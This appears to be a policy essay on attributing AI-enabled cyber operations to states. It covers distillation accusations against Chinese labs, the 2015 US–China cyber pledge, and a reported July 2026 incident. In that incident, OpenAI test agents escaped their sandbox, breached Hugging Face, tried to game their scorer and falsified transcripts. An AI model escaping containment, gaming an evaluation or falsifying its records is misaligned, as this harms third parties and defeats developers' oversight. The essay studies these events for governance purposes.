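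Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence" but does not claim that Beijing knew of them or ordered them. One of its findings suggests that officials did not know about part of the activity. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage, some of it from cameras outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a system for a Chinese city's police. Even a Chinese official who approved of distillation in general would hardly have approved of sending such material to an American company.

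Google reported in February 2026 that it had traced the extraction attempts on its models to private companies and researchers "all over the world", and that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. In one campaign, somebody used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not single out China, but its account doesn't contradict the agencies, who also accuse private companies. A government could still have been involved, because a commercial laboratory working for a ministry would not be on a list of known hacking groups.

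### Earlier official statements

The advisory was the most detailed of several American accusations. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo quoted by PC Gamer that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were engaged in industrial-scale distillation. The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

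Ukraine's computer emergency team has made an accusation closer to what a red line would cover. In July 2025 it concluded, with moderate confidence, that APT28 was responsible for the malware that took its commands from a language model.

### China's replies

China's Commerce Ministry first answered the accusations on 27 July, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said there was no evidence for them. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain their success, and that some Chinese models were already among the best in the world. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

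China's Ministry of Commerce replied the day after the advisory was published. In the statement carried by Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies use everywhere, including in the United States, and said it helps poorer countries catch up. The ministry sees a double standard because China lets American companies use its open models, while Washington treats the same practice as an attack. It also objected that security agencies were serving the commercial interests of a few companies and supporting unfair contract terms, such as bans on customers in whole regions. The ministry offered talks and threatened countermeasures, according to the full English text in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity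 advisory on Chinese AI* (2026).

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop "leveling false allegations", according to the ministry's transcript. The Associated Press reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its questions.

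The ministry is right that distillation is common. The agencies and Anthropic both call it a legitimate technique, and Google sells tools for it. According to an OpenAI statement reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI trained models on OpenAI's output. But this doesn't answer the complaint about access. Anyone may download an open model and learn from it on its owner's terms, whereas Anthropic describes access gained through false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. The ministry denied the accusation as a whole without addressing any of these methods.

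The ministry's argument about timing does not rule out distillation, because a developer can use distilled data late in training to refine an existing model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, only weeks after Anthropic introduced Fable 5, which is too short a time only for building a large model from scratch. The ministry could have made more of a difference between its accusers' accounts. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic's report describes is by Z.ai, which gave up. Moonshot may have bought its Fable data from a reseller, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have said so.

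Neither ministry responded directly to the claim that the government knew.

### What awareness amounts to

The agencies have used stronger words for a government's role in other cases. In August 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners described a group of hackers as "state-sponsored" (CISA, 2025). Less than two weeks before the distillation advisory, the FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit called another group "China-linked" in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). For the AI companies, the agencies wrote "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Under a directive that sets common standards for US intelligence analysts, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies followed it, they accept at least a one-in-five chance that the government did not know.

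The agencies also don't say what Beijing knew. It certainly knew of the accusations, because OpenAI had complained publicly in early 2025 and the Chinese embassy had called the April memo "pure slander". But only evidence that officials knew Alibaba's internal plans would tell a foreign government anything about how Beijing supervises its companies.

Even if the Chinese government knew everything the companies were doing, that would not make China responsible for their conduct. A state is responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. State investment in the company is not enough by itself, and neither is a national policy of catching up with American AI, since a company can pursue that goal in many ways. To show direction, an accuser would need something like an order to distill a particular model, or a grant that depended on doing so.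 China could also become responsible by adopting the conduct as its own, but the Commerce Ministry defended distillation in general and denied what the agencies alleged.

Awareness matters more when a state has a duty to act on what it knows. In *Corfu Channel*, where British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The court based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

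That rule is hard to apply to distillation because someone must first identify a right of the United States that the companies violated. Breaking Anthropic's terms of use does not violate such a right, just as it did not in the GTG-1002 case. Trade secrets are a more promising basis. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to protect confidential business information against dishonest acquisition, and a model's hidden reasoning might qualify, though answers that any customer can buy hardly would. The complaint against China would then be that it failed to provide this protection, not that it took the data.

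### Terms of use and red lines

A company writes its terms of use alone and can change them at any time. If breaking them counted as breaking an international agreement, Anthropic could widen China's obligations by editing its terms. China would never accept this, and the United States would probably not accept Alibaba setting rules for American laboratories. Using stolen cards and keys is more serious because it is a crime in most countries, but a crime by a company's staff is still not a breach by their government.

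The United States can still punish the companies. KEYT reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions, and a proposal in Just Security would combine them with export restrictions. These measures require a case against Moonshot or Alibaba, but not against the Chinese state.

Distillation could still help somebody cross a red line on capability. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, had a leading model from another American company solve them, and used Anthropic's Claude mainly to grade the answers.

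Under a limit like the Beijing clause on cyberattacks, American and Chinese evaluators could each test GLM 5.3 without knowing where its skills came from. Evidence of distillation might help them decide which models to test first.

### What agencies know and rarely publish

A provider sees little beyond its own accounts. The FBI can obtain and combine records from several providers, banks and cloud companies, which helps when a company spreads its requests over many services. The NSA may intercept messages between a company's managers and officials, and a human source may have attended a meeting or copied a document. An accuser would probably need intercepted messages or a human source to prove that the Chinese government knew about the copying, let alone ordered it, because a Claude account would not normally contain evidence of either.

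If an agency publishes an intercepted conversation, the speakers learn that their line isn't safe, and others who use the same equipment may conclude the same about theirs. An accurate description of a meeting that only five people attended can put the source's life in danger. The agency may lose years of future intelligence by proving one accusation, so it tends to publish its conclusion without the evidence.

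The attack on Sony Pictures shows that public evidence can take years to follow an accusation. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities in malware and infrastructure, and said it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources. Many security researchers were unconvinced. A month later the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years. In 2018 the Justice Department published a long criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, based largely on email and social media records that the FBI had obtained with search warrants and could make public.

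The same approach might work for the claims against the six companies, since much of the evidence is on American servers. It would work less well for the claim about awareness, which depends on what people in Beijing said to one another. If the accusation concerned a treaty, the government with the best reason to demand that evidence would also be the one the NSA most wants to hide its methods from.

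The US government can instead show secret evidence to allies and ask them to sign the accusation. Their signatures would make it somewhat more credible to other countries, provided the allies had examined the evidence themselves. Foreign partners joined the August 2025 advisory on Chinese hackers, but only US agencies issued the one on distillation.

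## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which no state ordered

People directed all the operations described so far, even where an AI did most of the work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts open models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. For several days, neither company knew whose agents they were.

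### Ten days from break-in to admission

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and exploit them. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents escaped from the closed test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for something that would help them cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

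Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August, instead dates the contact to 16 July.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. These attacks were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, and at first nobody connected the two. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that both companies were probably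 looking at the same attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

Two longer reports followed on 26 August: a 37-page account by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (Fortune, 2026). The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had something like a chain of command. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own test results.

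### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can learn from its own machines. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company correctly inferred that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack, and that their software seemed to be built on a security research tool. It could not tell which model the agents used, but thought the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards of a company's hosted model or run an open model that had none.

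Hugging Face named no suspect and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary" and did not raise the possibility of an accident, which few people would have considered. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that he had expected something like this, but from a criminal group.

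It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the name of the OpenAI server or how it interpreted it. The name could have meant that OpenAI was behind the attack, that OpenAI was another victim, or that somebody had planted the name as a false flag. OpenAI must have sounded like a worried customer when it called to ask about its own data.

Several of the usual clues would have pointed to a human attacker, and perhaps to a state. The agents stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, which an intelligence service might well want from an AI company. They spread through the network over a weekend, when a human attacker might expect fewer defenders to be watching. They were also numerous and well coordinated, which Anthropic had stressed in describing GTG-1002. Working hours, another of Anthropic's clues in that case, don't help attribute an attack by agents that never stop.

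The content the agents opened was a better clue. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym and a similar test. A spy with access to so much valuable material would be unlikely to seek out the answers to a test. But a victim can recognize this clue only if it knows the test exists.

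### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the attack had come from a Chinese company's model, and thinks it would then have been an international crisis. This is plausible, because one of Hugging Face's two explanations was an unrestricted open model, and Graham Webster of Stanford University told Hendrix that no American model offered near-frontier ability in a form that people could download. Anyone who preferred this explanation would mostly have been thinking of Chinese models, and could easily have gone on to suspect China. But the use of a Chinese model doesn't show that China is responsible, since others use these models too. Russia's APT28 had used a Chinese open model against Ukraine, and Hugging Face, an American company, used one, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack after the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests. Bulletin of the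 Atomic Scientists (2026) observes that the model that attacked Hugging Face was American.

The two investigations came together on 20 July because OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials. A Chinese laboratory that found an American company's credentials among its agents' files might not have made the same request. It would have had to consider the risk of prosecution in the United States and whether its own government would prefer to say nothing. Without such a request, Hugging Face would have kept looking for an attacker, probably with the FBI's help but without the records that explained what had happened.

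### What OpenAI's records settled

The developer's records established whose agents these were and corrected the earlier account of their motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said much the same on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved, so they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The correction makes little practical difference to Hugging Face, but in a dispute between states the motive could decide whether an intrusion counts as espionage, sabotage or an accident. The victim's logs contain only indirect evidence of that motive.

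A developer can have the records without knowing what is in them. OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as May, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. After an alert on 27 June led them to the ExploitGym agents, the company's responders advised that the test need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. If a journalist had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had attacked Hugging Face, the company could have denied it in good faith. A government that relied on its own developers' word could make the same mistake, so a false denial doesn't prove a cover-up.

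The agents had also interfered with the evidence. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the false entries were meant to deceive the scorer, not a human investigator, but anyone who uses such transcripts as proof still has to check them against other logs, preferably ones the agents couldn't reach.

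The outside investigators were unpaid. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

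This was enough to give a good picture of what the agents did and why. A hostile government would also want to know what instructions the staff had given, who saw the early alerts, and whether anybody had let the agents carry on because the results were useful. According to The Decoder, METR itself wants deeper inquiries after such incidents, covering which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and which training runs had encouraged the behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts.

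### A runaway agent as an excuse

A state can now order an attack and claim it was an accident. Suppose that Arland's intelligence service sends AI agents into a laboratory in Besk to copy its research. When Besk traces them, Arland apologizes and says they escaped from a test. Nobody can dismiss that explanation as absurd, because OpenAI's agents really did escape from a test. The traces in Besk would be the same whether or not Arland ordered the attack, and Arland can withhold or forge the records that could show an order.

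Outsiders could expose a faked accident more easily if they expected accidents to have a history. Other companies hold parts of the history of OpenAI's accident. On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face about its own data, when a guilty party would have had little reason to draw attention to itself. Arland could forge its internal logs afterwards, but it would find it harder to plant dated messages with independent companies in advance.

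More subtly, Arland could arrange a real accident. Its engineers could give agents an impossible task, put the answers on a server in Besk and leave a gap in the test environment's defenses. The agents might then break into the server without being ordered to. Investigators would find genuine transcripts of agents misbehaving, and proof that Arland planned the accident would have to come from the engineers or their messages.

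Whether an accident excuses a state depends on which rule the state has broken. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not generally require intent, so a treaty could make each state responsible for any agent its own agencies run, whatever the agent was meant to do. Besk would then have to show that Arland's service ran the agents, but not that anyone ordered the theft. The treaty could also require governments to supervise private developers' dangerous tests. Arland would then gain less by claiming that an agent escaped, because it would be admitting a failure of supervision.

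Such rules would also give states a reason to hide genuine accidents. A milder penalty for prompt reporting would help, though a state planning an attack could also take advantage of it. That state would have to weigh the milder penalty against the risk of giving investigators a reason to ask for its records.

Courts within one country can investigate intent by demanding documents and questioning witnesses. Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was easier for Delangue to be generous because the two companies were by then working together on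 the investigation. A government that believed a rival had attacked it would probably want more than an assurance from the rival's company.

The Hugging Face attack came closer than GTG-1002 to the autonomous attack that the Beijing statement describes, because the agents chose their target themselves, whereas humans approved the main steps of the Chinese campaign. The financial harm seems to have been modest, which may keep the incident below the statement's threshold. The evidence is very strong for two links in the five-link chain, that an attack happened and that AI carried it out, but the remaining links concern a state's role, and no state was behind this attack.

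### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it recognized the connection, but the Australian government waited much longer to be told about another incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, but the government was not told until 10 September, at least ten days later and 84 days after the access.

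Australia is an American ally and had little reason to see the intrusion as a hostile act by Washington. If Chinese officials had found an American AI agent in a health database in June, they could have spent most of the summer treating it as an American intelligence operation. American diplomats could not have corrected them, because even the company responsible apparently had no explanation until August.

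### The US–China incident channel

In September, the United States and China announced a channel meant for situations like this. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of what they now call super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The fact sheet does not define the incidents the channel covers.

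Before the summit, the US government wanted AI companies in the US and China to police themselves and share information that could stop AI-linked cyberattacks from spreading, according to anonymous sources cited in *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026). The leaders then met but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

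Analysts disagree about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia, if it happened in China, would count under Triolo's version but probably not under Chan's.

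Chan's threshold would spare both governments many minor notices. But nobody knows on the first day of an intrusion how much harm it will do, and a quiet intrusion into an important network can look like preparation for a larger attack. An early explanation would be most useful in these cases, so the lower threshold seems better, at least for government networks and critical infrastructure.

Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report what it doesn't know. Each would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold with the other and assign technical staff to the work. The companies would also need a reporting deadline. In the Australian case, even a reliable direct line between the two governments would have carried no information before August.

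Confidentiality is another problem. A useful notice might reveal an unreleased model or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. The companies' exchange on 20 July suggests a modest way to begin. The developer's side could send a list of stolen credentials or affected accounts, and the victim's side could check it against its own records, without either opening its network to the other. A match would be good evidence of whose agents were involved, but it would not show that they acted without orders.

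A notice is also more credible if it arrives before the victim has accused anyone, because the sender is then admitting something it might have kept secret. A state that expects discovery could still send an early notice as cover. Nguyen, who worked on US–China cyber discussions for more than a decade, told Hendrix that trust had been low from the start and that the two sides would also need shared definitions. He doubted they would agree to anything before a major incident forced them to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

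By November the dialogue had begun, but the channel was still unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The understanding on military operations that he reported from Shenzhen did not concern the channel. Public accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the line is now in use or whether the two governments have agreed what to report on it.

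## The US–China cyber pledge of 2015, judged by attribution

The United States and China had agreed on a cyber hotline once before, in September 2015, when they also accepted a limit on what their governments could do. The agreement did not involve AI, but it is the closest precedent for a red line without inspections. The two rivals made the same promise, and security companies and intelligence agencies then judged from outside whether China was keeping it.

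### What the two presidents promised

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the pledge at the White House on 25 September 2015. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or whole industries a competitive edge. The ban expressly covered trade secrets and other confidential business data.

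Because of the condition about intent, the pledge did not cover most espionage. Chinese hackers could steal a fighter aircraft's plans from an American contractor for China's air force without breaking the pledge, but not an airliner's plans to help a Chinese manufacturer compete with Boeing. The same break-in at the same company could therefore be allowed or forbidden, depending on the intended use of the files.

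The words "knowingly support" made the pledge stricter in one way than the general law on state responsibility. A ministry that kept paying a contractor it knew was stealing for Chinese companies would arguably break the pledge, even if it had not ordered the thefts. An accuser would still have to show that the ministry knew about them. The pledge also doesn't specify whose secrets it covers, so stealing from a Japanese company for commercial advantage would seem to break it too.

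The pledge was not a treaty, set no penalty and gave nobody the job of deciding whether a breach had occurred. The governments promised to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year, and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), Obama said that the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that his government would be watching. He accepted that Xi could not answer for all 1.3 billion people in China, but kept the option of sanctions.

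### How accusations led to the pledge

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded, but the chairs of both congressional intelligence committees backed it. FireEye, the security company that later bought Mandiant, thinks reports like this one gave the US government the political support to confront Beijing.

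The Justice Department indicted five PLA officers in May 2014, the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial cyber espionage. The officers were in China, where the United States could not arrest them. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against hackers who steal trade secrets, and by the end of August the press had reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. According to *Cybersecurity firm* (Dilanian, 2015), Chinese officials rushed into last-minute negotiations because of the threat.

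Public attribution therefore played a large part in producing the pledge. As with the sanctions threatened over distillation, nobody had to prove that Beijing had ordered the thefts.

### CrowdStrike's accusation after three weeks

On 19 October 2015 the American security firm CrowdStrike announced that, starting the day after the pledge, hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers. Five were technology companies and two were pharmaceutical companies, according to *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015). CrowdStrike stopped every attempt before any data was taken.

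Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, based the attribution partly on the servers and software the hackers used, including a program that had also turned up in the theft of records from the health insurer Anthem. He had "a high degree of confidence" in the attribution, but the firm did not explain its method in detail or name the victims. A senior American official neither endorsed nor disputed the finding. A Chinese spokeswoman repeated that her government opposed all theft of commercial secrets.

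Even if CrowdStrike had identified the groups correctly, it had little evidence about their purpose. It inferred from the victims' industries that the hackers wanted trade secrets. emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) objects that states have plenty of security reasons to hack technology companies. China had broken into Google to spy on dissidents, and the United States had broken into Huawei to learn how to get into its equipment. A leaked American cable listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure, so China could regard drug makers as security targets too. The objection is a good one, because CrowdStrike had protected its customers by stopping the hackers early and so lost the chance to see which files they were after.

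It also couldn't say who had sent them. Alperovitch told eWEEK that he had no specific information on the chain of command. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, thought the Chinese government might well be keeping its word. An order to stop could easily take more than three weeks to reach every military unit and contractor, and some might ignore it at first. FireEye, a competitor that tracked many of the same hackers, called it "premature" to conclude that the activity was economic espionage.

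### FireEye's count

Eight months later, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted intrusions over time rather than asking whether a particular one broke the pledge. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them at organizations in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The data came from Mandiant's investigations and from customers of FireEye's products and services.

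FireEye plotted active compromises by month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives figures of more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016, a fall of at least 93 percent. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The count dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Counting break-ins has an advantage over judging single cases, because a constant error rate hardly affects the trend. If one in ten of these break-ins came from another country, and that share never changed, the count would still fall by the same proportion as the true number. According to Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's explanation of the decline. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage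 Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be abiding by its promise.

FireEye's chart, though, shows the compromises that were active in each month, so one that lasted a year would appear twelve times. FCW calls these figures intrusions, which makes them easy to misread as new break-ins. The 262 break-ins average fewer than seven new ones a month. If hackers broke into seven networks every month and stayed in each for ten months, 70 compromises would be active at any moment. If defenders then learned to throw them out after one month, the number would fall to seven, although the hackers were trying as hard as ever. FireEye gave no separate monthly count of new break-ins, so readers can't tell how much of the fall was due to better defense.

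The data for the last few months are also the least reliable, because victims often discover a break-in late. Mandiant had put the median delay at 146 days for 2015. At that pace, investigators would not yet have found most of the break-ins from spring 2016 by the time FireEye published that June. The delay can't explain a decline that began two years earlier, but it probably made the figures for the final months too low.

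The count also includes all kinds of espionage, but the pledge forbade only one. Since the pledge, thirteen of the groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Their victims included four firms connected with semiconductors, an American health care organization and a high-tech company where the hackers collected files on navigation software. FireEye does not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of these cases. Navigation software could interest a missile designer or a car maker, and FireEye admits that it's difficult to classify such a theft without seeing what happens to the data.

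### Why the number fell

The pledge can't have caused a decline that started fifteen months earlier. American pressure might have, since the decline began very soon after the May 2014 indictment of the five officers. In that case, attribution had worked before there was a pledge to verify, and the pledge confirmed a change already under way. But the timing is weak evidence of cause, particularly when so much else was changing in Beijing.

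Xi had been fighting corruption since taking power in late 2012, including by officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the earlier hacking may have been private work done on government equipment. Xi was also reorganizing the military, and Mike Oppenheim of FireEye told FCW that merging the PLA's cyber units may have contributed to an "administrative lull". The main reorganization came only at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. If the decline was partly such a lull, hacking should have picked up again once the merged units had settled in.

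The work may also have moved to another agency. Adam Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told a Senate committee that it shifted notably around 2015, away from military institutions and toward contractors affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. FireEye was counting the activity of groups it already knew, so a new contractor would not appear in the count until investigators had noticed it and connected it with China. The pledge would still apply after such a move, because "knowingly support" covers contractors, but a breach would be harder to prove. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* said that the government's involvement in such incidents can be very difficult to find.

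Some groups changed their targets. FireEye described one that had apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States. It still used American servers, and it compromised organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky told Reuters that another group had ended a spree of attacks on the American energy sector and turned to government targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. American companies would have seen fewer attacks from these groups, but whether China was keeping the pledge depends on what the groups took from their new victims and for whom they took it.

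Alternatively, the hackers may have become better at hiding. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in tactics. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools and infrastructure from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another group replaced many of its tools, probably because a published report had exposed one of them. These cases are evidence against a general order to hide. However, FireEye could examine only the intrusions it had detected, so a group that had learned to hide well would be missing from its data.

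A falling count is likely under several of these explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the count is 90 percent likely to fall if China has stopped and 60 percent likely to fall if its hackers have learned to hide. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then raise the chance that China has stopped from 50 to 60 percent. To be more certain, the observer needs evidence from inside the Chinese government, such as a copy of an order to stop or an intercepted complaint about one. The United States may have had such evidence in 2016, but it published none.

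### The accusations of 2018

By 2018 American officials no longer thought that China was complying. In November Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement and that its behavior had eroded over the past year. CrowdStrike ranked China as the most active state in its data for the first half of 2018, but that ranking covered every kind of espionage.

The main accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. It alleged that they worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there. Since about 2006 the group had allegedly stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies. Since 2014 it had also broken into firms that manage other companies'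 computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries.

This second campaign, which started in the year FireEye's count began to fall, may explain part of the decline. Hackers who break into a service provider can enter its clients' networks over connections the clients trust, so one break-in can replace dozens. An observer counting break-ins could have seen fewer of them while APT10 was gaining access to more companies. The indictment doesn't show how much of the decline this explains, since APT10 was only one group among many. The indictment also doesn't fit well with Joyce's account, because APT10 had apparently been at work throughout the period when others thought China was complying.

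Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the alleged activity violated China's commitment. The charges were conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. Prosecutors could prove these without showing that the hackers meant to help Chinese companies, and that intent is what separates a breach of the pledge from permitted espionage. The pledge plainly permitted some of the alleged theft, such as that of personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. The range of industries among the other victims suggests commercial motives, but CrowdStrike had made the same kind of inference in 2015.

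Another indictment, from October 2018, had better evidence of purpose. It charged intelligence officers from Jiangsu province and hackers working for them with stealing designs for a jet engine used in airliners. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a comparable engine at the time. But the alleged thefts ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge.

Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand blamed APT10 on the day of the American indictment or the day after, and Japan supported them. Britain had obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, and the G20 countries had adopted the principle a month later, so the allies could complain that China had broken a commitment to them. They claimed different degrees of certainty. Canada was almost certain about who had compromised the service providers but called those hackers only "likely associated" with the ministry. The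 first four countries share intelligence closely with the United States, so their agreement may rest partly on the same evidence.

China denied the accusations, as it usually does when governments accuse it in public. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the United States was fabricating facts, that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and that Washington should withdraw the charges. The evidence was not tested at trial because both defendants were in China.

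### The delay and what followed

Almost three years and three months passed between the pledge and the APT10 indictment. The accounting firm PwC and the defense company BAE Systems had described the attacks on service providers in April 2017, about 20 months before the US government named anyone. Part of the gap arose because prosecutors need names and evidence fit for a court, while a company can simply describe a group and its tools. Governments also choose when to make accusations, and in December 2018 Washington was in trade talks with Beijing. The two governments had reaffirmed the pledge at a ministerial meeting in October 2017, when, by the American account, APT10 was still breaking into companies.

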